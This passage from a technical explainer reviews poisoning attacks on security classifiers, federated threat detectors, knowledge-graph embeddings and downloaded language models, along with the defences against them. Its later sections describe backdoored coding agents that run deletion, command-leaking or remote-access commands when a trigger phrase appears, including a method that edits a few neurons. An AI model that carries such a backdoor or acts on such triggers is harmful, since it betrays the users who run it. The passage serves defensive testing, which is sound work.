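Suppose an attacker flips the label of the example with 6 terms from relevant to irrelevant. The irrelevant average rises from 2 to 3, the relevant average rises from 7 to 7.5, and the boundary moves to 5.25. The classifier now discards a real report with 5 terms, which it would have accepted before. A flipped label affects both averages because it moves an example from one class to the other.

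Real classifiers may tolerate some flipped labels and then fail suddenly. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a test on a small quantum classifier in which some attack traffic was relabelled as harmless. With 5% or 10% of the 1,134 attack labels flipped, the classifier still caught every attack in the test set, but with 15% flipped it missed 38.7% of them. A tester who stopped at 10% would have concluded that the classifier was fully resilient. The exact threshold may not be reliable, because the classifier's clean accuracy varied widely with the random starting point (standard deviation of eight percentage points).

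An attacker can also flip labels in data that the system has already stored. Some intrusion detectors keep a replay buffer, a small store of old examples that they train on again at every update so that they can still detect earlier attacks. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) poisoned such a buffer in a detector trained on CICIDS2017, a public collection of labelled network traffic. Flipping labels cut the detector's accuracy from 0.9995 to 0.0053 at a "budget" of 1%. The budget seems to mean how much old traffic the buffer held rather than how many labels the attacker flipped, so the result isn't comparable with a 1% poisoning rate elsewhere. That collapse would be obvious to anyone who checked the detector, but a backdoor in the same buffer was much less visible. Overall accuracy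 stayed above 0.97, while the attack succeeded on 95% to 100% of traffic carrying the trigger, a pattern in packet timing.

Attackers who can't change labels can use a clean-label attack, in which they craft samples that do harm even when labeled correctly. For example, an attacker could write two web pages about a card game whose cards are named after malware, each with 6 security terms. Anyone would correctly label these pages irrelevant, but adding them to the toy classifier's training set still raises the irrelevant average to 18/5 = 3.6 and the boundary to 5.3, slightly further than the flipped label did. *SAGE* (2026) points out that crafted samples pass inspections that would expose a flipped label immediately.

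Attackers can craft training samples that make a more complex model misclassify one chosen target. In feature collision, the attacker adjusts a harmless sample until the model's internal representation of it nearly matches the target's. Training on the sample, with its correct label, then pulls the target onto the harmless side of the decision boundary. The attacker also has to get the samples into the training data, which may be cheap. *SAGE* cites earlier work that found an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset by buying expired domains that the dataset still pointed to. A team that collects threat reports from a long list of old blogs could have the same problem.

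A backdoor moves the classifier's decision boundary for inputs that contain a trigger and leaves it almost unchanged for other inputs. For example, suppose a toy malware detector adds up points for suspicious features and flags any file that scores more than 5. The attacker picks a trigger, such as an unusual but harmless value in the file's header, and submits harmless programs that contain it and score 7. Their correct label is "benign", but the detector would flag them. Training can fix these errors without affecting other files by giving the trigger a weight of −3, which lowers the programs' scores to 4. Adding the trigger to malware that scores 7.5 then lowers its score to 4.5, so the detector misses it, though it still catches the same malware without the trigger.

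In the toy detector, the attack also depends on the choice of files. If the attacker's harmless programs had scored only 1, the detector would already have classified them correctly, so training would probably have given the trigger little or no weight. The detector would still catch malware that scores 12, because the trigger only lowers the score to 9.

### False alarms that become training data

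Shafee and colleagues simulated an attacker who gets analysts to assign wrong labels instead of changing the labels directly. They started with 31,281 tweets, 11,074 of them about security, and a neural network that Bessani, Ferreira and other researchers had developed to tell the two kinds apart. For each security tweet, they used a language model specialised in security text to find the three most important words. ChatGPT-4o then rewrote the words around these three so that the tweet described something harmless but still read like a security alert. Keeping only two words made the fakes less convincing, while keeping five tended to leave real security content in them. The researchers refined the prompt over five rounds and accepted it once the classifier mistook more than 80% of the rewritten tweets for security text.

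Three security professionals then each checked a third of the fakes. They knew the texts were fake and removed 1,340 that they judged didn't resemble security text. The classifier accepted 9,402 of the remaining 9,734, or 97%. If the removed texts count as failed attacks, the success rate is 85%. ChatGPT-4o, which had written the fakes, did better as a classifier but still accepted 75% of them.

The final step was to feed the accepted fakes back into training. Shafee and colleagues assumed that analysts would confirm all 9,402 as real alerts and that the team would retrain on confirmed alerts. They added the fakes in random batches over seven rounds, labelled as security-related:

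| Round | Fakes so far | Real reports missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 734 | 638 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 921 | 910 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 890 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 1,508 | 1,500 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 7,242 | 750 | 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 8,734 | 3,876 | 2,399 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
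| 7 | 9,402 | 5,537 | 2,373 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

F1 stayed above 0.90 until the training set contained 4,500 fakes, then fell to 0.57 by the end. If the team trained on the whole dataset, fakes made up about 29% of the texts labelled security-related after the third round and 46% after the seventh. An attacker would therefore have to get thousands of fakes past analysts before the classifier became much worse, which gives the team time to notice.

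The fifth row contains a mistake. The number of missed reports halves between rounds 4 and 5, yet recall falls from 0.85 to 0.77. The other rows imply a test on roughly 11,000 real security tweets. Missing 750 of those would give a recall of about 0.93, whereas a recall of 0.77 would mean missing about 2,500. The recall, precision and F1 in that row fit the overall trend, so the error is probably in the counts. The whole dataset also contains only about 11,000 security tweets, so the test may have included some that the classifier had trained on.

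The bigger uncertainty is what caused the decline. The first row already includes 500 fakes, so the table has no clean starting point, and there is no control in which the classifier was retrained the same number of times without them. The pattern of errors is also odd, because labelling harmless texts as security-related should make a classifier accept too much, but most of the extra errors were real reports that it missed. Shafee and colleagues explain this as a gradual distortion of the decision boundary. A control with the same number of randomly chosen mislabelled tweets would show whether the crafted wording mattered.

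The assumption about analysts is the weakest part of the simulation. The three professionals judged whether a text looked like security text, and the researchers reused those judgments as if the professionals had confirmed a real threat. An analyst on duty could look up the flaw number in a fake alert and find that it doesn't exist, but might be handling hundreds of alerts and wouldn't know in advance that some were fake. The experiment shows what happens to a classifier if analysts confirm thousands of fakes, but it doesn't measure how often analysts would confirm a fake.

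### Why outsiders can plant a malware backdoor

Malware detectors need far more training data than most security companies can collect themselves. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) put the requirement at tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because there is so much of it, including in-house programs and many versions of popular ones. Companies therefore take many of their files and labels from sharing platforms such as VirusTotal.

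Attackers can plant a clean-label backdoor through a platform that scans uploaded files and shares them with companies for training. The attacker uploads harmless programs containing a trigger, and the platform's antivirus engines correctly label them benign. Companies download the files and train their classifiers on them. Months later, the attacker releases malware with the same trigger so that the classifiers will mistake it for benign software. The attacker never needs access to a company's systems or influence over the labels.

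Severi and colleagues were among the first to show that this could work. They used SHAP, which estimates how much each feature of an input contributes to a model's decision, to choose the trigger's features and their values. Their main target was a detector based on decision trees and trained on 600,000 labelled Windows programs from the public EMBER dataset. They poisoned 6,000 of these files, or 1%, using a trigger that changed 8 of 2,351 features. The detector then recognised fewer than 3% of the malware files it had caught before the attack when they contained the trigger. With only 1,500 poisoned files, it still recognised fewer than half. Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

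Those results assume that the attacker can set any feature. Most EMBER features are hashed summaries of the file, which are very difficult to change deliberately. Severi and colleagues found 17 features that a tool could edit directly in a real program. When the attacker could change only these, the strongest kind of trigger at 1% poison succeeded on about 44% of triggered malware in one test and 55% in another. Doubling the number of poisoned files made the attack roughly as strong as the unrestricted one. A much weaker attacker, with a surrogate model and a fifth of the training data, reduced detection of triggered malware by only 11% with 1% poison and 40% with 4%.

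The researchers also tested whether the altered programs still worked. All the harmless programs that could take the trigger kept their benign label, and 61% to 66% of the malicious ones still worked as intended. These losses matter little because an attacker needs only some of the files to work. The method also worked on other file types. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, a PDF malware detector recognised only 21% of triggered files, and at 2%, an Android detector recognised 43%.

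Most attackers don't need a backdoor that lets any malware through. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) designed a backdoor that mainly protects the attacker's own malware family. They computed a trigger that works in combination with features the family's samples already share, so it does less for other malware. They tested it on 149,534 Android apps with a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 100 apps.

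Across ten malware families, the attack succeeded on 74% to 98% of the chosen family's triggered samples. It also succeeded on 9% to 66% of other families' malware carrying the same trigger, so the backdoor was much more selective in some cases than in others. The poisoned detectors' F1 on clean apps was between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for the unpoisoned detector. The attack succeeded least often on Airpush, whose samples often had so many malicious features that a small trigger couldn't outweigh them. When Yang and colleagues built the triggers into actual app code for three families, the attack succeeded on 79% to 93% of samples.

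Work from 2026 has focused on the harmless files that carry the trigger. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered harmless Windows programs so that the detector scored them as suspicious, then added the trigger. As in the toy detector, this makes the model more likely to learn to rely on the trigger. They attacked two neural networks that read a program's raw bytes. With 320 poisoned files, or 1% of the training set, the success rate on the older network rose from 5% with the trigger alone to 73% with the better of two versions of the method. On the newer network it rose only from 10% to 14%, but a stronger trigger from earlier research raised it above 99%. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points in the main tests.

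The poisoned files could also pass through a realistic labelling process. Xin and colleagues submitted 100 samples from each version to VirusTotal, and only 1% drew enough detections to count as malware under a common rule. However, the attacker must be able to query the detector before its update and see its scores, which is a demanding requirement. The researchers checked only that the altered programs had a valid file structure, and did not run them. Success rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of around 20 percentage points across five random seeds on the older network.

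Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, got a similar improvement by poisoning harmless files that already resembled malware. On a 2024 version of EMBER, poisoning a random 1% of the training set with rare trigger values gave a success rate of about 16%. Poisoning the same number of malware-like files raised it to 99%. They changed only feature values, without building the programs, so a real attacker might succeed less often. Still, a tester who poisons files at random could badly underestimate the risk.

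### Detectors that learn from a graph

All of these classifiers judge each tweet, file or traffic record separately. A graph neural network also uses the connections between items, for example between a server and the malware that contacts it. Wang and colleagues describe the usual method, called message passing, as two repeated steps. For each node *v*, the network first combines the representations of its neighbours *N*(*v*), then uses the result to update the node's own representation:

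*m*(*v*) = Aggregate({*h*(*u*) : *u* in *N*(*v*)})

*h*′(*v*) = Update(*m*(*v*), *h*(*v*))

After two rounds, a node's representation depends on nodes two links away. Suppose server C, with a suspicion score of 0.9, links to file B, which links to file A, and both files have a score of 0.6. In each round, a node's new score is halfway between its own score and the average of its neighbours' scores. After two rounds, C's score is 0.71. If an attacker lowers A's starting score to 0, C's final score drops to 0.64. With a cut-off of 0.7, the network now misses C, although the attacker changed neither C nor its link to B. If this happens during training, the network also learns from the distorted scores.

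Wang and colleagues consider attacks of this kind particularly hard to detect. But they argue from how these networks work in general, which doesn't establish how much poisoning a working malware or intrusion detector could withstand. A team with a graph-based detector should measure that itself.

### Cleaning the training data

The most direct defence is to find poisoned samples and delete them before training. Severi and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in their 2020 study. Clustering identifies tight groups of similar files, since files with the same trigger resemble each other. The spectral signatures method flags files that stand out along the main direction in which the data varies. An isolation forest flags rare files by measuring how easily random splits separate each one from the rest.

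They tested each method against a trigger made of rare values and another made of values that often occur together in harmless software. There were 6,000 poisoned files among about 300,000 labelled benign:

| Defence | Rare values: poison removed | Rare values: clean files lost | Common values: poison removed | Common values: clean files lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
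| Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 328 | 45,000 |
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 204 | 8,927 |

The isolation forest removed all the poisoned files with rare values, along with less than 4% of the clean files, and the retrained detector recognised 99% of malware containing the trigger. But the isolation forest only worked on the 32 most important features. On the full feature set, it found about 1% of the poisoned files. Clustering removed more than a third of the harmless files and still missed much of the poison.

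None of the methods worked well against common values. At the time this seemed less serious, because that attack was weak. With the 17 editable features, it succeeded on only 17% of triggered malware. Utomo and colleagues found that the attacker no longer has to give up so much. These are some of their results for 1% poison in malware-like files:

| How the attacker chose trigger values | Success, EMBER 2018 | Poison found | Success, EMBER 2024 | Poison found |
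|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Values common together in harmless files | 87% | 0% | 72% | 3% |
| High but not extreme values | 94% | 6% | 93% | 29% |

The success rates are for detectors trained with the poison still in place, and "poison found" is the share that an isolation forest would have removed before training. The attack with the rarest values looks strongest in a test without defences but would fail against an isolation forest. Testers should therefore find out which defence the system uses before they choose an attack, or they may test only the attack that the defence stops.

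*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method that combines clustering with repeated training. A stealthy attacker adds few samples, so the largest cluster of benign-labelled data is probably clean. The defender trains a model on that cluster and all the malicious samples, then measures the model's error on every other cluster. The defender adds the clusters with the lowest error to the training set and repeats the process until 80% of clusters are included. Poisoned clusters tend to stay out of the training set because a model trained on clean data misclassifies them.

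The defender can then either discard the remaining clusters or overwrite their most important features with values from clean data. On traffic from the Neris botnet, discarding the clusters reduced the attack success rate to between 0% and 6.5%, but F1 was as low as 86% in some settings. Overwriting the features left a success rate of up to 11%, with F1 between 91% and 95% and a false positive rate of at most 0.08%. The method was worse at finding a subtler trigger that imitated normal traffic, but that trigger also produced a weaker attack.

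Defenders can also try to remove a backdoor with trusted data. Severi and colleagues tested Selective Amnesia, which trains a neural network on random labels to make it forget its task, then retrains it on verified clean data. Clean data equal to 1% of the training set did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and with 10% it fell further but not to zero. For a training set the size of EMBER's, 5% would be 30,000 files. An expert might have to examine each one, which few teams could do for every update.

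Methods that inspect the finished model or its inputs have also done poorly against the newer attacks. MNTD, for example, learns to recognise backdoored models by training on clean and poisoned ones. Yang and colleagues measured its AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.92 against the strongest disguise in the 2020 attack, but no more than 0.57 against Jigsaw Puzzle, even though they trained 4,608 models for it to learn from.

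Xin and colleagues had similar results with three other defences. STRIP, which checks whether a prediction stays the same when the input is mixed with clean data, missed every triggered file even when set to reject 5% of clean ones. Fine-pruning, which removes rarely used parts of the network and retrains it on clean data, lowered the attack success rate by only about seven percentage points, from 95% to 89% on the older network. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for samples that the network learns unusually quickly, found none of the 320 poisoned files on the older network and cut clean accuracy from 99% to 56%. On the newer network it reduced the attack success rate to zero, but that figure would be misleading if reported alone, because clean accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance.

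Another option is to train separate models on separate parts of the data, which can give mathematical guarantees. Severi and colleagues ruled this out for their setting because it reduces performance too much.

Shafee and colleagues tested no defences against the attack they simulated, but limits on feedback retraining would be the natural one, and their figures suggest which limits might help. A cap of 500 newly confirmed reports per round would have delayed the 4,500th fake from round 3 to round 9, but it would also have slowed learning from real reports. A fixed test set of verified reports, which never receives analyst feedback, would probably have been more useful. F1 fell by more than four points in round 4, so a team that rejected any update with a drop of more than two or three points would have kept the previous version. This check would not stop a backdoor like Jigsaw Puzzle, which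 leaves F1 on clean samples almost unchanged. To deal with such a backdoor, the team would also need to record the source of each training sample, so that it could remove everything from a suspect source and retrain.

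## Tampered models and model updates

Cleaning the training data does not stop an attacker who changes the model itself. A threat-intelligence team can face this problem if it trains a detector jointly with other organisations and one of them is malicious or compromised, or if it downloads a model whose weights already contain a backdoor.

### How members train a shared detector

Security teams would often like to learn from each other's incidents but can't hand over the records. Federated learning lets them train one detector while each keeps its own data. A coordinator sends the current weights *w* to all *n* members. Each member trains on its own data and returns an update *u*, the change that training made to the weights. The coordinator then adds the average update to the old weights:

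*w*(new) = *w* + (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*

The members repeat this for many rounds. A common version gives more weight to members with more training examples, so a member can gain influence by overstating how many it has.

A real update contains one number for every weight in the model, but a single number is enough to show the weakness. If nine honest members send 1 and a malicious one sends 100, the average is (9 + 100)/10 = 10.9. The attacker can also aim for a particular average, such as −1, by sending −19, because (9 − 19)/10 = −1. To plant a backdoor, the attacker can train a backdoored copy of the detector and multiply the resulting update by ten, which cancels the division by ten.

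A malicious member could also flip labels in its own data and then train on it normally. *FLAegis* (2025) classes this as data poisoning and reserves "model poisoning" for updates that the attacker crafts directly. Crafted updates give the attacker more freedom, because they don't have to come from training on any data.

### Alternatives to the average

Robust aggregation rules limit how much a few members can change the result. Four common ones are:

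- The median takes the middle value for each weight, or the average of the two middle values if *n* is even.
- The trimmed mean drops the *k* highest and *k* lowest values for each weight and averages the rest.
- Krum keeps one member's whole update and ignores the others. If the coordinator expects up to *f* malicious members, Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the smallest total.
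- Clipping shrinks any update that exceeds a size limit, then takes the ordinary average.

All four work well against the update of 100. The median and the trimmed mean are both 1. If the coordinator configures Krum for three malicious members, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its five nearest neighbours. The total is 0 for an honest update and 5 × 99² = 49,005 for the malicious one, so Krum keeps an honest update. Clipping at 2 turns the 100 into a 2 and gives an average of 1.1.

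Coordinated attackers can do better by sending values that an honest member might have sent. Suppose seven honest members send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which have a mean and median of 1. If three malicious members each send 0.8, the ten values in order are 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and the median falls to 0.85.

| Rule | Nine updates of 1, one of 100 | Seven honest updates averaging 1, three of 0.8 |
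|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.9 | 0.94 |
| Median | 1 | 0.85 |
| Trimmed mean (*k* = 3) | 1 | 0.875 |
| Krum (*f* = 3) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Clipping at 2, then mean | 1.1 | 0.94 |

Against this attack, the plain mean does better than the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Krum does worst because it favors updates that are close to each other, and the three malicious ones are identical. Even a shift of 0.15 can do harm, because the attackers can push in the same direction every round. Malicious updates are also harder to detect when the members' data differ, because honest updates are then further apart.

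The attackers don't need to see the honest updates. *FLAegis* assumes that they see only their own, but they can estimate the range of honest updates by first training honestly on their own data. *XFED* (2026) cites several studies in which crafted updates got past robust aggregation rules, and proposes a version of the attack in which the compromised members don't communicate.

Robust rules can also weaken threat detection. Suppose nine members send 0 and the only member to have seen a new worm sends an honest 5. The mean is 0.5 but the median is 0, so the shared detector learns nothing about the worm. Some federated systems also encrypt individual updates so that the coordinator sees only their sum, which makes it much harder to compute a median or run Krum.

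### Experiments on detectors and graph embeddings

*BRFID* (2026) tested a federated intrusion detector on CICIDS2017, the same network traffic that Ariffin and colleagues used. One of the three members flipped labels in its own data, at four rates. The shared detector, an ensemble of all three members' models, started with an accuracy of 0.9996 and stayed stable at every rate, even without a defence. The malicious member's own model became much less accurate, which would help a coordinator identify it.

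This result is only partly reassuring because the attack was crude, even though a third of the members is a large share. If the ensemble decides by majority vote, two honest members can outvote a malicious one. The malicious member also made no attempt to hide or to plant a backdoor.

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues tested a subtler attack in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (2020). The members were gateways that monitored traffic from connected devices such as cameras. The attacker controlled some of the devices but none of the gateways, and added small amounts of attack traffic to the data from which the gateways learned what was normal. In tests on traffic from 46 devices, this planted a backdoor that made the shared detector accept malicious traffic, and it evaded the defences of the time. Vetting members would not have helped, because the gateways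 sending the poisoned updates had not been compromised.

Organisations can also use federated learning to build embeddings for their separate knowledge graphs. Each trains on its own facts, and a coordinator combines the embeddings of items that several graphs share, such as Mirai, so a poisoned embedding can reach every member. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which poisoning spread from one participant to another in this way.

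Zhou, Guo and colleagues designed such an attack in *Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024). The attacker couldn't see the victim's graph, so the attacker inferred which relations it contained, then trained a model on false facts and used it to prepare updates that gradually moved the victim's embeddings towards those facts. In a test using TransE, a simple embedding method, on a graph of relations between English words, the victim's model predicted the chosen false facts 100% of the time, and its performance on other facts barely changed. The success rate could be lower on a threat graph, which is larger and messier.

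### How many members could an attacker control?

Much of the early research assumed that an attacker controlled a large share of the members. *XFED* puts the share typically needed for a successful attack at around 20%. In a system that trains on a million phones, that would mean compromising 200,000 of them. An attacker could instead register fake members, but these would have to get past the system's identity checks.

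In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that attackers in deployed systems would control far fewer members than most papers assumed, and found that simple, low-overhead defences were then enough. They tested only attacks on general performance. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues had studied backdoors in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They found that success depended largely on the share of members who were attackers, and that clipping updates and adding a little random noise limited the attacks.

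When clipping limits each member's update to *C*, *f* malicious members in a group of *n* can contribute at most *f* × *C*/*n* to the average, so their influence depends on their share of the group. With a limit of 2, ten attackers among 10,000 phones can contribute at most 0.002, while one attacker in a group of ten can contribute up to 0.2, a hundred times as much.

A group of companies that trains a shared threat detector is much closer to the second case. Its members have contracts and security staff, so each is harder to compromise than a phone, but compromising just one member of a ten-member group gives the attacker 10% of the group. The reassuring results for large systems therefore don't apply. A tester should simulate one and two malicious members, with both crude and coordinated updates, and include both a backdoor and an attack on general accuracy.

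### Poisoned models for coding agents

Downloading a model also carries an older risk, ordinary malware in the model file. Files in the pickle format can run code as soon as a program loads them, which attackers exploited in the nullifAI incident on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. The SafeTensors format prevents this, but as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out, it does not address malicious behaviour in the model itself.

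In November 2026, Microsoft researchers published several works on that second problem. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such an attack works. Although this work is about coding rather than threat detection, the agents the researchers tested have much in common with agents that read threat reports.

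The attacker fine-tunes an open model on poisoned data and publishes it as an improved version. The victim runs it in a harness, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its commands. When a trigger phrase appears in a file or a tool's output, the model issues a harmful command. The researchers tested three kinds: deleting the project, leaking every command the user types, and giving the attacker remote access.

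Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models, with four and nine billion parameters, on about 2,400 clean coding sessions mixed with poisoned ones. With up to 10 poisoned sessions for every 100 clean ones, the command-leaking attack never worked in projects unlike the training tasks. At 25 per 100, the three attacks worked in 33% to 63% of such trials, and at 50 per 100 in 84% to 95%. Each poisoned session also came with a matching clean one, to teach the model not to act without the trigger, so at the highest rate poison made up 50/(100 + 50 + 50) = 25% of the training data. This is far above the 1% that was enough for malware classifiers, so the result mainly concerns attackers who control the whole fine-tuning process. Syros and colleagues contrast it with *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), in which the attacker only adds documents to the model's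 pretraining text. That backdoor also survived later clean training.

Poisoning made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have given the attack away. The researchers therefore added a short round of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. On one benchmark of terminal tasks, the smaller model scored 31.0% when clean, 24.1% after poisoning and 35.6% after the extra training. The larger model recovered less fully. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it scored 54.3% when clean, 47.4% after poisoning and 47.3% after the extra training. Most of the remaining gap came from runs that exceeded the time limit.

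The extra training left the backdoor intact, with success rates of 96% and 84% at the end. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites earlier studies in which backdoors also persisted when someone adapted a poisoned model to a new task. A security team should therefore not expect fine-tuning a downloaded model on its own reports to remove a backdoor. The extra training here was short, at most 22 steps, and longer training might have more effect.

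Syros and colleagues also made a version of the backdoor that worked only if the harness included a particular tool. With the tool, it succeeded 63% of the time in the smaller model and 95% in the larger one, and it never succeeded without the tool. A tester who removes tools from an agent to make testing safer could therefore switch off the backdoor. It is better to keep every tool available but make its effects harmless.

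An agent that reads threat reports would be an easy target for such a trigger because it processes text that outsiders wrote. The attacker could put the phrase in a blog post. These experiments don't show how reliably a poisoned extractor would drop or invent a remedy, so a team would need to test that on its own system.

### A backdoor without training

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons. Their method, Lazarus, uses dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on normal output. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had found the basic idea in February 2026.

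In the layer they edited, each neuron has a gate that controls how strongly it acts. If the gate's score is *z*, its output is

silu(*z*) = *z*/(1 + e^(−*z*))

For *z* = −6 this is about −0.01, and for *z* = 6 it is about 5.99. The attacker sets a neuron's gate weights so that *z* is strongly negative on normal text and positive after the trigger. They set its output weights to make one word piece of the malicious command more likely. The next neuron supplies the next piece, so a command of seven pieces takes about seven neurons.

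*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a backdoor made by editing a few of a model's neurons. In an eight-billion-parameter model built for terminal work, the researchers edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons and needed only 23 example sessions to fit the edits. The model then produced the backdoor command in at least 98.8% of tests with the trigger and in none of the normal tests. On a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate was 51% with 23 examples and 84% with about 2,400. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique.

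### Checking a downloaded model

The simplest check is to record who published a model, which model they started from and what they changed. A digital signature makes part of this record verifiable. The publisher hashes the model file and signs the hash with a private key, and the user checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature means that the file hasn't changed since the key's owner signed it, but the model may still be unsafe, because an attacker can sign their own poisoned model and an insider can tamper with a good one before the publisher signs it. Users often download compressed or merged versions, which the original signature doesn't cover.

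A trusted publisher's name also offers limited protection. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two releases of Microsoft's agent software on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, contained code that stole login credentials. These were software packages rather than models, but a team that trusts every release from a well-known publisher would have installed them.

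If the original model is available, the team can compare its weights with those of the suspect model. Zeng and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little, while Lazarus changes a few groups of weights a lot. This comparison would probably miss a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, like the one in *Kerkoporta*, and would certainly miss one that was already in the original.

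An AI-built detector without access to the original model flagged 91.4% of Lazarus-edited models and 9.7% of clean ones. That false positive rate is a serious problem if tampering is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 downloaded models contain such an edit. The detector would flag about 9 of those 10 and about 969 clean models, so around 1% of its alarms would be correct. The detector could still help a team decide which models to examine more closely.

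Microsoft released research on another kind of scanner in February 2026. It looks for the trigger itself and relies on three observations about backdoored language models:

- They tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and prompting them with the special markers of their chat format can make them reproduce fragments, including the trigger.
- The trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much less varied.
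- Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how closely the model's reactions fit these patterns. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported few false positives. It needs access to the weights, so it can't check a model that runs on someone else's servers. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that generates a different false remedy for each report would be harder to find.

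Some backdoors have no trigger phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that repaired code correctly but inserted an extra line when the code came from the Linux kernel. The models recognised the kernel from file paths and coding style, so a search for a fixed phrase would find nothing. Similarly, a threat extractor could in principle treat reports about one hacking group differently from other reports.

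Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, as warning that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". A resilience test can at least measure what a team's own checks catch. The tester plants several known backdoors, including one without a fixed trigger phrase, in isolated copies of the extractor, mixes these with clean models, and counts how many tampered and clean models the checks flag.

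Teams can also limit the damage from a backdoor that gets through. An extractor only has to return facts, so it can run without network access or permission to execute commands. That stops the attacks in *Kerkoporta*, but it doesn't stop the extractor from leaving out a remedy. To find such omissions, teams could run a second, unrelated model on a sample of reports and compare the results. Extractors make many mistakes even without an attacker, so teams should look for disagreements that cluster around one phrase, product or group.

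## False facts in graph embeddings and query answering

A model that nobody has tampered with can still give wrong answers if it learned from a graph that contains false facts. Embedding models are particularly vulnerable because they infer each answer from the pattern of facts around an item, so a false fact can change the answers to questions about other facts.

### How embeddings fill gaps

An embedding model represents each entity as a point and each relation as a move from one point to another. To guess a remedy for BrickerBot, the model starts at BrickerBot's point, makes the "has remedy" move and returns the nearest entity. TransE, an early and simple model of this kind, scores a possible fact (*h*, *r*, *t*) by how far the move misses:

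score(*h*, *r*, *t*) = −‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖

The bold letters are the embeddings of the subject, relation and object, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. A fact that fits perfectly scores 0, and worse fits score lower. Training adjusts the embeddings until true facts score higher than made-up ones.

Real models use hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show how poisoning works. Suppose the graph lists four true remedies for BrickerBot, all of them ways to reinstall a device's firmware, and the model has placed all four at (1, 0). An attacker adds *k* false remedies, all ways to reset a password, which the model has placed at (0, 2). To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that training leaves these objects where they are and picks the prediction **p** (BrickerBot's point plus the "has remedy" move) with the smallest total squared distance to the listed remedies. That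 point is their average:

**p** = (4 × (1, 0) + *k* × (0, 2))/(4 + *k*)

| False facts | Prediction | Distance to true remedies | Distance to false remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 2.24 |
| 2 | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.75 | 1.49 |
| 4 | (0.50, 1.00) | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 5 | (0.44, 1.11) | 1.24 | 0.99 |

The answer flips once the false facts outnumber the true ones. If training used plain distances instead of squared ones, the prediction would stay at (1, 0) until that point and then jump to (0, 2). In both versions, an attacker would need 41 false remedies to flip the answer for malware with 40 true ones, so items with few facts are the easiest targets.

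Every malware family with a remedy shares the "has remedy" move, so a few false facts will hardly change it. They mostly shift BrickerBot's point, which also changes the model's predictions about which devices BrickerBot targets and which attacks it launches, even though the false facts concern only remedies. In real training the objects' points shift too, so the number of false facts needed will differ.

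The BusyBox query from the example graph requires more than one move. Query2Box, the model in the main experiment below, represents a set of possible answers as a box. It moves and resizes the box for each relation, uses a learned network to combine two boxes where the query contains "and", and returns the entities closest to the result. The network always produces a box, even if no entity meets both conditions.

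### Attacks on single predictions

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, carried out the first systematic study of such attacks. Their attacker picks a true fact that the model ought to predict and tries to make it look implausible:

1. Find the direction in which moving the subject's point would lower the target fact's score fastest.
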